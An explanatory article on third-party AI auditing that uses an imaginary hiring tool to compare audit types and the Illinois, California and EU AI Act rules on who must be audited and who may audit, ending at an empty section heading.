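# Third-party AI auditing: who should be audited, and who may audit

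## What an AI audit is and why its reach is disputed

An AI audit checks an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the system's maker and its user. Accountants, food inspectors and product-safety laboratories have long done comparable work in other industries. AI auditing is newer, and governments have only begun to require it. Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of the companies that train the most capable models when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Other proposals would cover ordinary business software, including tools that screen job applicants.

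An imaginary tool of that kind helps distinguish the terms. A small software firm, the vendor, buys access to a large language model from an AI developer. The vendor uses the model to build a product that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A hospital group buys the product and interviews only applicants who score above 70. A nurse who scores 68 hears nothing more. She has dealt only with the hospital group, though the developer and the vendor also contributed to the result.

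### Who does the checking, and what it amounts to

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audit policy in the United States, sets out the usual way to classify audits, which is by the auditor's relation to the thing audited. In a first-party audit, the vendor's own staff examine its tool. In a second-party audit, the vendor's customer or another contract partner examines the tool, or hires someone to do so. For example, a hospital group might send a consultant to check whether the tool meets the terms of purchase. In a third-party audit, an independent body becomes involved specifically to audit the tool, usually against standards set in advance.

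Many people would call an audit of the vendor's tool third-party even if the vendor paid an accounting firm to do it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, instead classes paid contractors, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party auditors and keeps "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. By that definition, the Illinois law does not require third-party audits, since the developer hires the auditor.

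Sources also disagree about whether uninvited investigations count as audits. A reporter might send the hospital group matched applications under different names and find that the tool discriminates. *Outsider Oversight* credits journalists, academics and non-profit groups with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but notes that their work is not conventionally considered auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* does count such work as auditing and considers it vital. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter and requires formal access to the system. Without that access, the reporter could show that scores differ, but she could not read the vendor's records to learn why, or whether the vendor already knew.

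An evaluation is narrower than an audit. Suppose an engineer feeds the tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and measures the gap in scores. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, this kind of testing produces information about whether a product meets a requirement, but not a statement that it does. An auditor would take the engineer's measurement, add the vendor's development records and perhaps interviews with staff, compare all of it with a criterion, and report whether the tool meets it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* treats that last step as essential because the people relying on the audit cannot act on it without an outcome such as pass or fail.

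There is less agreement on how blunt an audit's outcome should be. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "assurance levels" for how much confidence outsiders should place in an audit's conclusions. These range from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible.

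Certification adds a written statement by an outside body that the tool meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps call a statement issued by the vendor itself a supplier's declaration of conformity, which they consider suitable mainly where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Accreditation is a higher body's formal finding that the certifier is competent and impartial. It does not directly cover the hiring tool. The 2020 edition of the international vocabulary for this field, which NIST reproduces, also lists testing, certification and accreditation as separate activities.

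The chain of checks ends with accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies attest to their own compliance with the international standard that governs them, though peer assessment by similar bodies can add some outside scrutiny. Individual auditors need vetting too. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) distinguishes the credentials a person earns, as a chartered accountant does, from the accreditation an audit firm receives. An accredited firm could still send the hospital group someone who has never examined a language model.

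### Four things an auditor can examine

The auditor of the hiring tool could examine the language model, the vendor's product, the hospital group's use of it, or one of the companies involved.

An auditor with access only to the model could measure whether it rates the same career history differently under different names, which is useful to every firm building on the model. But the auditor would not know what instructions the vendor sends to the model, how the vendor turns its answers into a score, or that the hospital group sets its cutoff at 70. Yet *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

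An audit of the system covers the vendor's whole product: the software that extracts text from uploaded files, the instructions, the model and the scoring formula. If the extraction software dropped everything after the second page, applicants with long careers, who are mostly older, would lose the most. The product would disadvantage them even if the model passed every test for age bias.

Davis and colleagues study this class of failure, which aerospace engineers have audited since the 1960s. They use the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a cautionary case. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues trace the crashes largely to integration failures, in which the company updated control software without adequate review and pilots lacked training for the errors that followed. They draw on the aerospace rule that evidence must come from the same level as the fault,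 so a system-level fault needs a system-level test.

There is little sign yet that people know how to do integration well in AI audits. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents and found 58 that made integration central to an AI audit. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised a method rather than applying an existing one, and 12.1% concerned hiring. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review omits newer work.

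An audit of the deployment would start with the hospital group's real applicants. The auditor could calculate what share of men and what share of women clear the threshold of 70, and find out whether recruiters ever look at anyone below it. A product that seems even-handed across all the vendor's customers may still screen out one group at this hospital, with this threshold and these applicants. The findings would not carry over to the next employer, and the auditor could not easily explain them because the hospital group cannot inspect the model.

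An organisation-level audit examines how a company runs itself, including who can approve a release, how staff handle complaints and how well the company protects its data. At the vendor, the auditor might learn that nobody repeats the fairness tests when the AI developer replaces the model with a newer version. Testing the current tool would not reveal this, and it may matter more than the current scores. But sound procedures do not prove that the nurse with 68 points was assessed fairly.

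Brundage and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for auditing whole organisations, at least for frontier developers, the companies that train or substantially extend the most capable general-purpose models. They warn of "abstraction error", which is examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. A developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or have a model stolen, and tests of its public products would miss both. They deliberately exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems, so the hospital group and probably the vendor fall outside their scheme. They accept that risky settings also need assessments at the point of use, and add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

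Audit findings go out of date, whatever the unit audited. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers keep changing models and the software around them. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it when those conditions no longer hold.

### Where the demand came from

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers make claims precise enough for evidence to support or undermine them. They observed that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology around it, rather than its publicity about safety.

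Third-party auditing was one of ten recommendations, and it answered a specific difficulty. Developers have fair reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and dangerous capabilities private, but the same secrecy lets them avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged access could check the claims without publishing the secrets. The report described four forms this could take:

- an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish;
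- auditing wholly inside government, with several agencies involved;
- auditing by one or more private expert organisations;
- internal auditing, with some of the results made public.

The paper did not choose among them. It expressed doubt that licensing auditors was feasible in so varied a field, suggested that a narrower licence might work, and left open who would pay. It called for a task force to study the options and said private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

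*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) makes a more definite proposal for automated systems on which lives or savings depend, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and financial trading. Developers would assess risks before deploying a system, keep an audit trail like an aircraft's flight recorder, and follow the rules of each jurisdiction. Independent auditors would then apply rules with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. Insurers could refuse cover to companies without an audit, courts could treat auditing as part of reasonable care, and agencies could require it. Each industry would decide which systems needed these measures.

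They modelled AI auditing on financial auditing, which they credit with an "infrastructure of trust" despite frauds such as Enron's in 2001. Their argument relies heavily on this comparison. They acknowledge that specifications for automated systems did not yet exist, whereas financial auditors had accounting principles that a regulator required public companies to adopt. Perhaps for that reason, they preferred incentives to mandates at first, with licences for auditors as a later possibility.

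For several years, developers mostly tested their own models and published summaries. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) describes such self-reporting as commonplace, with notable exceptions, and records growing calls for compulsory external audits. Brundage and colleagues (2026) report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is evidence that outside testing can help, but the developers chose to cooperate, usually under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and had considerable influence over the testing's timing, scope and publication.

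Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, and Illinois adds a check by an outside party.

### What people disagree about

Bills differ on whom the audit duty should cover. Faveri and Auld describe amendments to a Canadian bill that would classify recruitment and hiring software as "high-impact", allowing a commissioner who suspected a violation to order an audit. The imaginary tool would fall under that bill but not under the Illinois duty, which applies to large developers of frontier models. Even if the AI developer behind the tool had to undergo an Illinois audit, the nurse would gain little from it, because the engrossed text of the Illinois General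 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns catastrophes such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

The question of who may audit is just as open. Faveri and Auld caution governments against assuming that competent auditors already exist. Brundage and colleagues (2026) want an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of them work at organisations that test AI models, so they know the practical obstacles but also have a stake in the market they describe.

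The remaining disagreement is over which risks an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues (2026) list deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Falco and colleagues concentrate on physical, emotional and financial safety and set social justice aside, which might exclude discrimination in hiring from the audit.

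An audit can miss a deadly hazard if its criteria don't cover it. Faveri and Auld cite the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. An audit firm had examined the facility against a supplier code of conduct that did not cover structural soundness. Some people therefore want a shared risk taxonomy, an agreed list of risks defined clearly enough that different auditors would classify the same case the same way.

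Five positions have formed around these questions:

- Audit every system that makes important decisions about people, which would include the hiring tool however small its vendor.
- Limit the duty to uses that the law classes as high-risk, and leave other software alone.
- Limit it to the largest developers, whose models sit underneath thousands of products like the vendor's.
- License auditors first, and require audits only once there are people fit to do them.
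- Impose no private audit duty at all, a position with some support among the critics quoted by Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*.

Some of these positions combine easily. Brundage and colleagues (2026), for instance, focus on frontier developers and want accredited auditors, but accept that a hospital's use of AI may need its own assessment.

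## Auditing every system that makes important decisions about people

The broadest proposals would require an audit of the hospital group's hiring tool because it helps decide who gets a job, regardless of the vendor's size or the language model's power. California's legislature considered such a requirement for more than a year, but the bill lost its audit clause in August 2026 and then expired.

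### Why advocates want a broad duty

Much of the harm that worries advocates comes from fairly simple software. A common example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk than white defendants, even after accounting for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis, cites this finding as a success for outside scrutiny. Northpointe, a specialist firm, developed COMPAS, which needed so little computing power that no law aimed at frontier models would cover it.

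Northpointe disputed the finding, arguing that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. This is a different test of fairness from ProPublica's. Researchers later showed that an imperfect score generally cannot pass both tests when the two groups reoffend at different rates. So a law that requires an audit also has to specify which test to use, and a broad law has to do this for many kinds of decision.

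Advocates also point out that the people affected often cannot tell that anything is wrong. The committee's analysis describes how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. Those users could post pictures and compare the results, but the nurse who scored 68 doesn't see her own score or anyone else's. Discrimination law mostly relies on someone in her position suspecting a problem and complaining, while a routine audit would not depend on her suspicions.

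Another argument is that a list of risky uses drawn up in advance will have gaps. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied other airlines with booking software that listed American's own flights first in every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. Few lawmakers would have thought to put flight listings or photo cropping on a list of dangerous software.

Trade unions and civil rights groups also argue from equal treatment. In the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Tazamisha Alexander, a county benefits worker and union board member, notes that California already forbids people to discriminate in employment, housing and healthcare. She concludes that "Automated Decision Systems need to be held to the same standard." This supports applying the same law to software and people, but it does not by itself justify compulsory audits, since the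 law does not make employers hire an auditor to check their human recruiters. Advocates can reply that one piece of software may repeat the same mistake across thousands of applicants and many employers.

### What researchers and auditors proposed

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work. They then ran an anonymous survey of this group, which drew 152 responses, and interviewed ten industry leaders.

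They found that some methods and tools were becoming common, but that auditors shared no clear definition of an audit. Outsiders therefore had little way to verify a company's claim that someone had audited its product, and the claim itself could do harm by reassuring people without good reason. The paper made six recommendations:

- require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards;
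- notify people when an algorithm helps make a decision about them;
- require disclosure of key audit findings so that other experts can review them;
- consider real-world harm, including through standard ways to report incidents and respond to them;
- involve the people a system is most likely to harm;
- evaluate auditors formally, and possibly accredit them.

The survey is good evidence of how auditors worked in 2022 and the obstacles they faced, but weaker evidence that compulsory audits would reduce harm, partly because many respondents would gain work if audits were required.

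Raji also co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, which is more guarded about what a duty to audit could achieve. It faults policy proposals for paying too little attention to third parties. One of its targets is the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested that internal audits might be "better than regulations" and pointed to corporate reporting on environmental and social matters as a model. Raji and her co-authors see that field as a warning, because conflicts of interest have compromised its audits. They looked at auditing in finance, health and environmental regulation, among other areas, and found recurring problems:

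- companies choose, pay or employ their own auditors;
- auditors struggle to get access;
- the standards are vague;
- companies keep unwelcome findings behind confidentiality agreements.

They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. On this view, a law that only required every vendor to hire an auditor would probably recreate these problems on a larger scale. Public institutions would also have to vet the auditors, secure their access and make sure somebody acts on the auditors' findings.

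ForHumanity, a non-profit founded by Ryan Carrier in 2016, has tried to supply some of the missing standards. It wants independent audits of all AI and autonomous systems that significantly affect people. Its volunteers write audit criteria covering ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, and it trains individuals to apply them. Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer, much like the compliant or non-compliant rules that Falco and colleagues proposed in a paper Carrier co-wrote. ForHumanity bars auditors from also advising the same client on how to pass.

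Yes-or-no criteria should help two auditors reach the same answer, and they make an audit cheaper to repeat. An auditor can easily confirm, for example, that the vendor keeps a record of its bias tests. But it is much harder to write a yes-or-no criterion for whether a four-point gap between men's and women's average scores is acceptable, and somebody has to choose the cutoff first.

### California's AB 1018

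Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 in February 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) names two sponsors, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action. The bill applied to software that profiles a person and produces a score, classification or recommendation used in a "consequential decision". In the final text, these decisions concern employment, education, housing, healthcare, financial services, insurance or government benefits.

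The imaginary hiring tool fits this description well. The vendor would be the "developer" and the hospital group the "deployer". The company that trained the underlying language model would usually not be covered, because the final text excludes generative AI that is neither intended nor advertised for profiling people in such decisions. The Illinois law would instead cover that company and leave out the vendor and the hospital group.

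The 2025 version would have required the vendor to evaluate its tool at least once a year for each use it approved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the evaluation would have covered accuracy, reliability and any likely difference in effect between protected groups. The vendor would also have had to hire an independent auditor to assess its compliance. The auditor would have had access to whatever information was reasonably necessary, and the public would have received a free summary. Early drafts also required deployers to submit their systems to audits, but that requirement was gone by September 2025.

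The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the audit provision "substantial but controversial" in its 2025 analysis and noted that earlier bills on the subject had lacked it. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025. That September, Bauer-Kahan postponed it for a year to allow more talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025).

The bill returned in August 2026. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), a notice from a business group opposed to the bill, reports that the latest amendments removed both the impact assessments and the third-party audits. Under the amended bill, developers would mainly have had to give deployers instructions and technical information. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a legislative tracker, shows that the bill was amended again on 28 August and was ready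 for a Senate vote on 30 August.

The session ended the next day, and CalMatters' bill record, *AB 1018* (2026), shows no Senate vote. California does not carry bills over from one two-year session to the next, so AB 1018 is dead, although the record still lists it as in progress in December. Its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

Even if the final version had passed, it would have given the nurse individual rights rather than an audit. The hospital group would have had to tell her that it used such a system. After a rejection, she could have asked which factors counted most, corrected errors in her data and appealed. She might not have received an explanation of the factors, though, because of an exception for sorting résumés by genuine job qualifications. An appeal also deals with only one person's case, so she would be unlikely to find out if the software were ignoring everything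 after the second page of every application.

AB 1018 also shows how hard it is to avoid lists. It defines a consequential decision by a long list, which would not have covered flight listings or photo cropping. The final text also does not mention criminal courts, so it probably would not have covered COMPAS.

### The other audit clauses California removed

AB 1018 was one of five California bills that lost an audit clause in 2025 or 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the other four in July 2026.

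| Bill | Subject | Audit clause removed | What became of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Large developers would hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed their own safety protocol, with results sent to the attorney general | Became law in 2025 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Operators would submit to regular independent audits and publish a free summary | Became law in 2025 |
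| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots available to children | Developers would undergo regular independent audits and give auditors all necessary documents | The governor vetoed it in October 2025 |
| SB 503 | Bias in healthcare AI | Developers would submit systems to independent auditors and publish a free summary | The legislature passed it in 2026 |
| AB 1018 | Consequential decisions about people | Developers would hire independent auditors and publish a summary | Expired in 2026 without a Senate vote |

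Audit clauses can fail even when their scope is narrow. SB 53 applied only to developers of the most advanced models, and SB 243 only to one type of chatbot, yet both bills lost their audit clauses in 2025.

The committee's explanation was that California lacked rules on who may conduct audits and what standards auditors must apply. It relied on a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee, and a missing framework is easier for her to fix than outright opposition to regulation. OCBC continued to oppose AB 1018 after the audits were removed from the bill, citing compliance costs, the risk of lawsuits and a patchwork of state rules.

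In the summer of 2026, California lawmakers accepted compulsory audits for a single product used by children, the companion chatbot, but dropped them for systems used in hiring, housing and healthcare. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the chatbot bill, SB 1119, on 10 September, amending the state's 2025 chatbot law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that it requires companion chatbot operators to submit to "independent child safety audits". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, can sue. For AI more generally, California set up a register of auditors and a process for approving independent verification organisations, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed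 in session's final hours* (2026) describes as groundwork for a voluntary system.

### Too many systems to audit

The obvious objection to a broad duty is that it would cover too many systems. If the vendor has 200 customers, each with its own threshold and applicants, auditing every deployment would take 200 audits for one modest product, repeated whenever the software changed substantially. In their letter, the trade groups described AI audits as "invariably complex", and even a much narrower duty may need more auditors than exist.

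Advocates have several ways to make the task smaller. One is to phase in the duty, starting with the systems that affect the most people. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AB 1018* summarizes an earlier version of the bill, which required audits only where a system's decisions affected at least 6,000 Californians over three years. That is still a low threshold, about 38 people a week on average, and a busy hospital group could reach it through job applications alone. Phasing in the duty also helps only if the supply of auditors grows in the meantime. Raji and her co-authors suggest a national system for reporting incidents, which could direct scarce auditors to the products that people complain about. It would work less well for harms that nobody notices, which are a large part of the case for auditing.

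Standard tests would reduce the cost of each audit. For hiring tools, New York City already prescribes a calculation that compares outcomes between groups. AB 1018 placed the later version of its duty on developers, so that one audit of the vendor's product could serve all 200 customers. But that audit might never examine the hospital group's cutoff of 70 or its applicants. Advocates want a broad duty largely because harm can arise from how a customer uses a tool and on whom.

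The remaining reply is to let more people audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* would add audits by researchers and civil society to official inspections and companies' own assessments. These outsiders could examine products that no paid auditor had reached, and a vendor could not choose or dismiss them. But they need data. ProPublica could test COMPAS because a Florida sheriff's office released the scores under a public-records request. A private employer does not have to answer such requests, so journalists could not run a similar test on the hospital group's applicants unless the law gave them access and protected the applicants' privacy.

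These measures make a broad duty more practical, mostly by narrowing it. A law could realistically require a standard bias calculation from thousands of vendors, but not, any time soon, a full investigation of each one with interviews, reviews of internal records and tests on every customer's applicants.

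## Limiting the duty to high-risk uses

A law can keep the number of audits manageable by covering only a list of AI uses that could seriously harm people. The best-known example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act. It classifies the vendor's hiring tool as high-risk but does not require anyone outside the vendor to examine it.

### The argument from proportionality

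Supporters of this approach want scrutiny to go where expected harm is largest, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its size. Other companies would avoid the cost. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Outside scrutiny is scarce and expensive, so auditing a harmless system wastes money or takes an auditor away from a dangerous one.
2. Expected harm depends mainly on what people use a system for.
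3. Lawmakers can identify the dangerous uses in advance, and somebody can reliably tell which systems belong to them.
4. The systems on the list actually receive the scrutiny that the rest avoid.

There is reasonable evidence that compliance is expensive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. It adds that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and a fixed audit fee would be a greater burden on them. This is a good reason to exempt some systems, but it doesn't determine which ones.

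Use clearly matters too, since the same language model can write a party invitation or score a nurse's job application, and a mistake in the second task does far more harm. But expected harm also depends on how often a system fails and how many people it reaches. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly denies an interview to 1% of 10,000 applicants, or 100 people, and a travel website that isn't listed as high-risk overcharges 10% of its 10 million customers by €20 each, or €20 million in total. It is not obvious which should be audited first. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses has no general threshold for the number of people affected, so a recruitment tool with one customer is in the same class as a tool with thousands.

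The Act's procedure is the best test of whether lawmakers can sort systems by risk in advance and whether those they list as high-risk then get outside scrutiny.

### How the AI Act classifies a system

The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the running example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital group is the "deployer". According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. The European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the main classification rule, gives two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

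The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk through Annex I, a list of EU product laws on goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law already requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Act therefore relies on lawmakers' earlier judgements about the danger of each type of product.

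The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route because the old definition of a safety component risked covering too much. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that detects a person standing in a lift's doorway would count, but one that predicts which floor the lift should wait on probably would not. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary procedure, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law.

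The other route runs through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential public and private services;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

A system on this list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. The provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

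- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their performance at work, can never use the exemption.

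The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a power to "self-declare". The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. Regulators at least learn from the registration that the system exists, although the Omnibus reduced the information providers must enter.

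The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on the boundary, with practical examples, but McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that a draft appeared only on 19 May. Even with examples, two honest providers may read the conditions differently, and researchers have begun to measure this problem.

The Commission's own examples also show a weakness in sorting by purpose. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of hiring cases, exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a searchable database for recruiters. The Commission reasons that such a tool has no material effect on who gets the job. But if the tool dropped everything after the second page, recruiters would miss much of older applicants' experience and could reject them because of a fault in a seemingly clerical task.

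The exemption would not help the vendor, because its product uses the extracted text to calculate a score. Freshfields explains that under the draft guidelines, only genuinely separable components with strictly procedural or preparatory functions can stay outside the high-risk class. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by describing a scoring product as a collection of harmless parts.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

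The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43 determines who checks compliance. The table combines the original provision, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, with the amended rules for products in the Council of the EU's final Omnibus text (2026).

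| Class of system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | The provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. |
| Annex III, the other seven areas | The provider assesses its own system. |
| Annex I, regulated products | The provider follows the procedure in the product law, which often involves a notified body. |

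In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems, a procedure the Act calls "internal control". The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, then declares that the system complies. It could still hire an outside auditor for reassurance, but the law would not require it.

The EU's use of self-declaration for systems it has classed as high-risk fits awkwardly with the proportionality argument. If Carnahan and Phelps are right about such declarations, the EU depends heavily on penalties and recalls. National regulators can demand a provider's documents, investigate complaints and order a system off the market. But they usually act after the system is in use, and somebody first has to notice a problem.

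The Act's preamble attributes the choice to the limited experience of existing certifiers, who knew product safety, while AI used in hiring or education posed different risks. EU lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 lets the Commission extend it to the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The EU thought outside scrutiny so scarce that it exempted even most high-risk uses from it. This may have been sensible, but it means the Act mainly limits who must do paperwork and take on legal duties, and only secondarily who must have an outside audit.

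### Three systems in the procedure

The vendor's hiring tool is high-risk under the employment part of Annex III. The Commission lists a nearly identical example, a system that scores applicants' answers and uses the ranking to decide who gets an interview. The vendor can't use the exemption because the score strongly influences the outcome, and the tool probably also profiles applicants.

The vendor then prepares its documentation, which a small company may simplify, and assesses the tool itself, so no independent party has checked the tool when it scores the nurse at 68. The vendor also needs a written agreement with the AI developer that supplies the language model, covering the information and technical access required for compliance. If the vendor later makes a substantial modification, it must repeat its own assessment.

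The Act bans some uses of face recognition, and Annex III covers only those that the law permits. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the list, also excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This part of the list would therefore usually exclude a gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph, but it would cover software that searches camera footage for anyone in a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* also includes software that finds public figures in media archives.

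The seller of the search software can assess it alone only if the seller has fully applied harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must review the company's quality management and technical documentation. If the software is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator does this review instead.

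Under this rule, outside assessment is compulsory until the standards are available, then optional for companies that can follow them. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. If the standards are ready by the new deadline, fewer face-recognition companies will need an outside assessment than under the original timetable.

Software that looks for tumours in scans is high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act if medical-device law requires a notified body to assess it. The notified body adds the Act's requirements to its medical-device review, so the manufacturer does not go through two separate procedures. The manufacturer can also build the AI quality controls into the system it already runs for medical devices.

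The proportionality argument is strongest for medical devices, because the most dangerous ones do get an outside check. But medical-device law already required that check, and the AI Act only broadened what it covers. A simple device that the manufacturer may certify alone under medical-device law does not become high-risk under the AI Act's rules for regulated products. Some other product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, as long as the manufacturer has also applied official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

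### How a company becomes a notified body

Each member state appoints a notifying authority to vet would-be assessors. A testing or certification company applies to this authority, naming the types of AI system it wants to assess and usually attaching an accreditation certificate as evidence of competence. The authority checks the applicant's expertise, resources and independence from the companies it would assess, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The applicant can start work only if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it relies on evidence other than an accreditation certificate.

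Assessors are designated for particular types of system. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for these types, some based on the product or use and others on the underlying technology. An assessor of the tumour software would need the code for medical devices (AIP 0111) and probably the code for systems that process images and video (AIH 0204). An assessor of the face-recognition software would need the code for remote biometric identification (AIB 0201) instead of the medical device code.

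There is no code for hiring software, so a notified body could not obtain a designation for recruitment tools. The EU is therefore unlikely to build a pool of officially vetted hiring auditors under the current rules. The Commission can add codes, but it would also need to extend compulsory outside assessment to employment, which would take time.

The Omnibus makes designation easier for companies that already assess regulated products, partly because notified bodies are in short supply. Where the product law provides for it, these companies can submit a single application covering both that law and the AI Act. In the meantime, many can assess AI requirements under their existing status if the authority has already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for full designation within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect, by late January 2028.

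Providers normally choose their own notified body. The Omnibus makes an exception when the same company, or group of companies, develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it. If that system needs an outside assessment and is not a regulated product, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The provider pays for it. The exception would cover a large AI developer that sold face-recognition software built on its own model. It would not cover the vendor's hiring tool, because the vendor buys its model and the tool needs no outside assessment.

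### The postponed deadlines

The high-risk rules had not taken effect by December 2026. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, with regulated products following a year later. The Omnibus, which the European Union published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved these dates only days before the first one. In the adopted text, the rules apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the hiring tool and face recognition;
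- 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, including medical devices.

The Council of the EU text attributes the delay of the Act's high-risk procedure to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. There was a practical case for waiting, since a provider can't easily prove that it meets requirements nobody has specified in detail. But the delay means there is no evidence yet on whether the procedure reduces harm.

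Some systems will remain outside the rules even after these dates. If the vendor starts selling its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. The vendor might therefore avoid the procedure for years by not making such changes, though this might be hard with software built on a fast-changing language model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

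### Vietnam's law and California's veto

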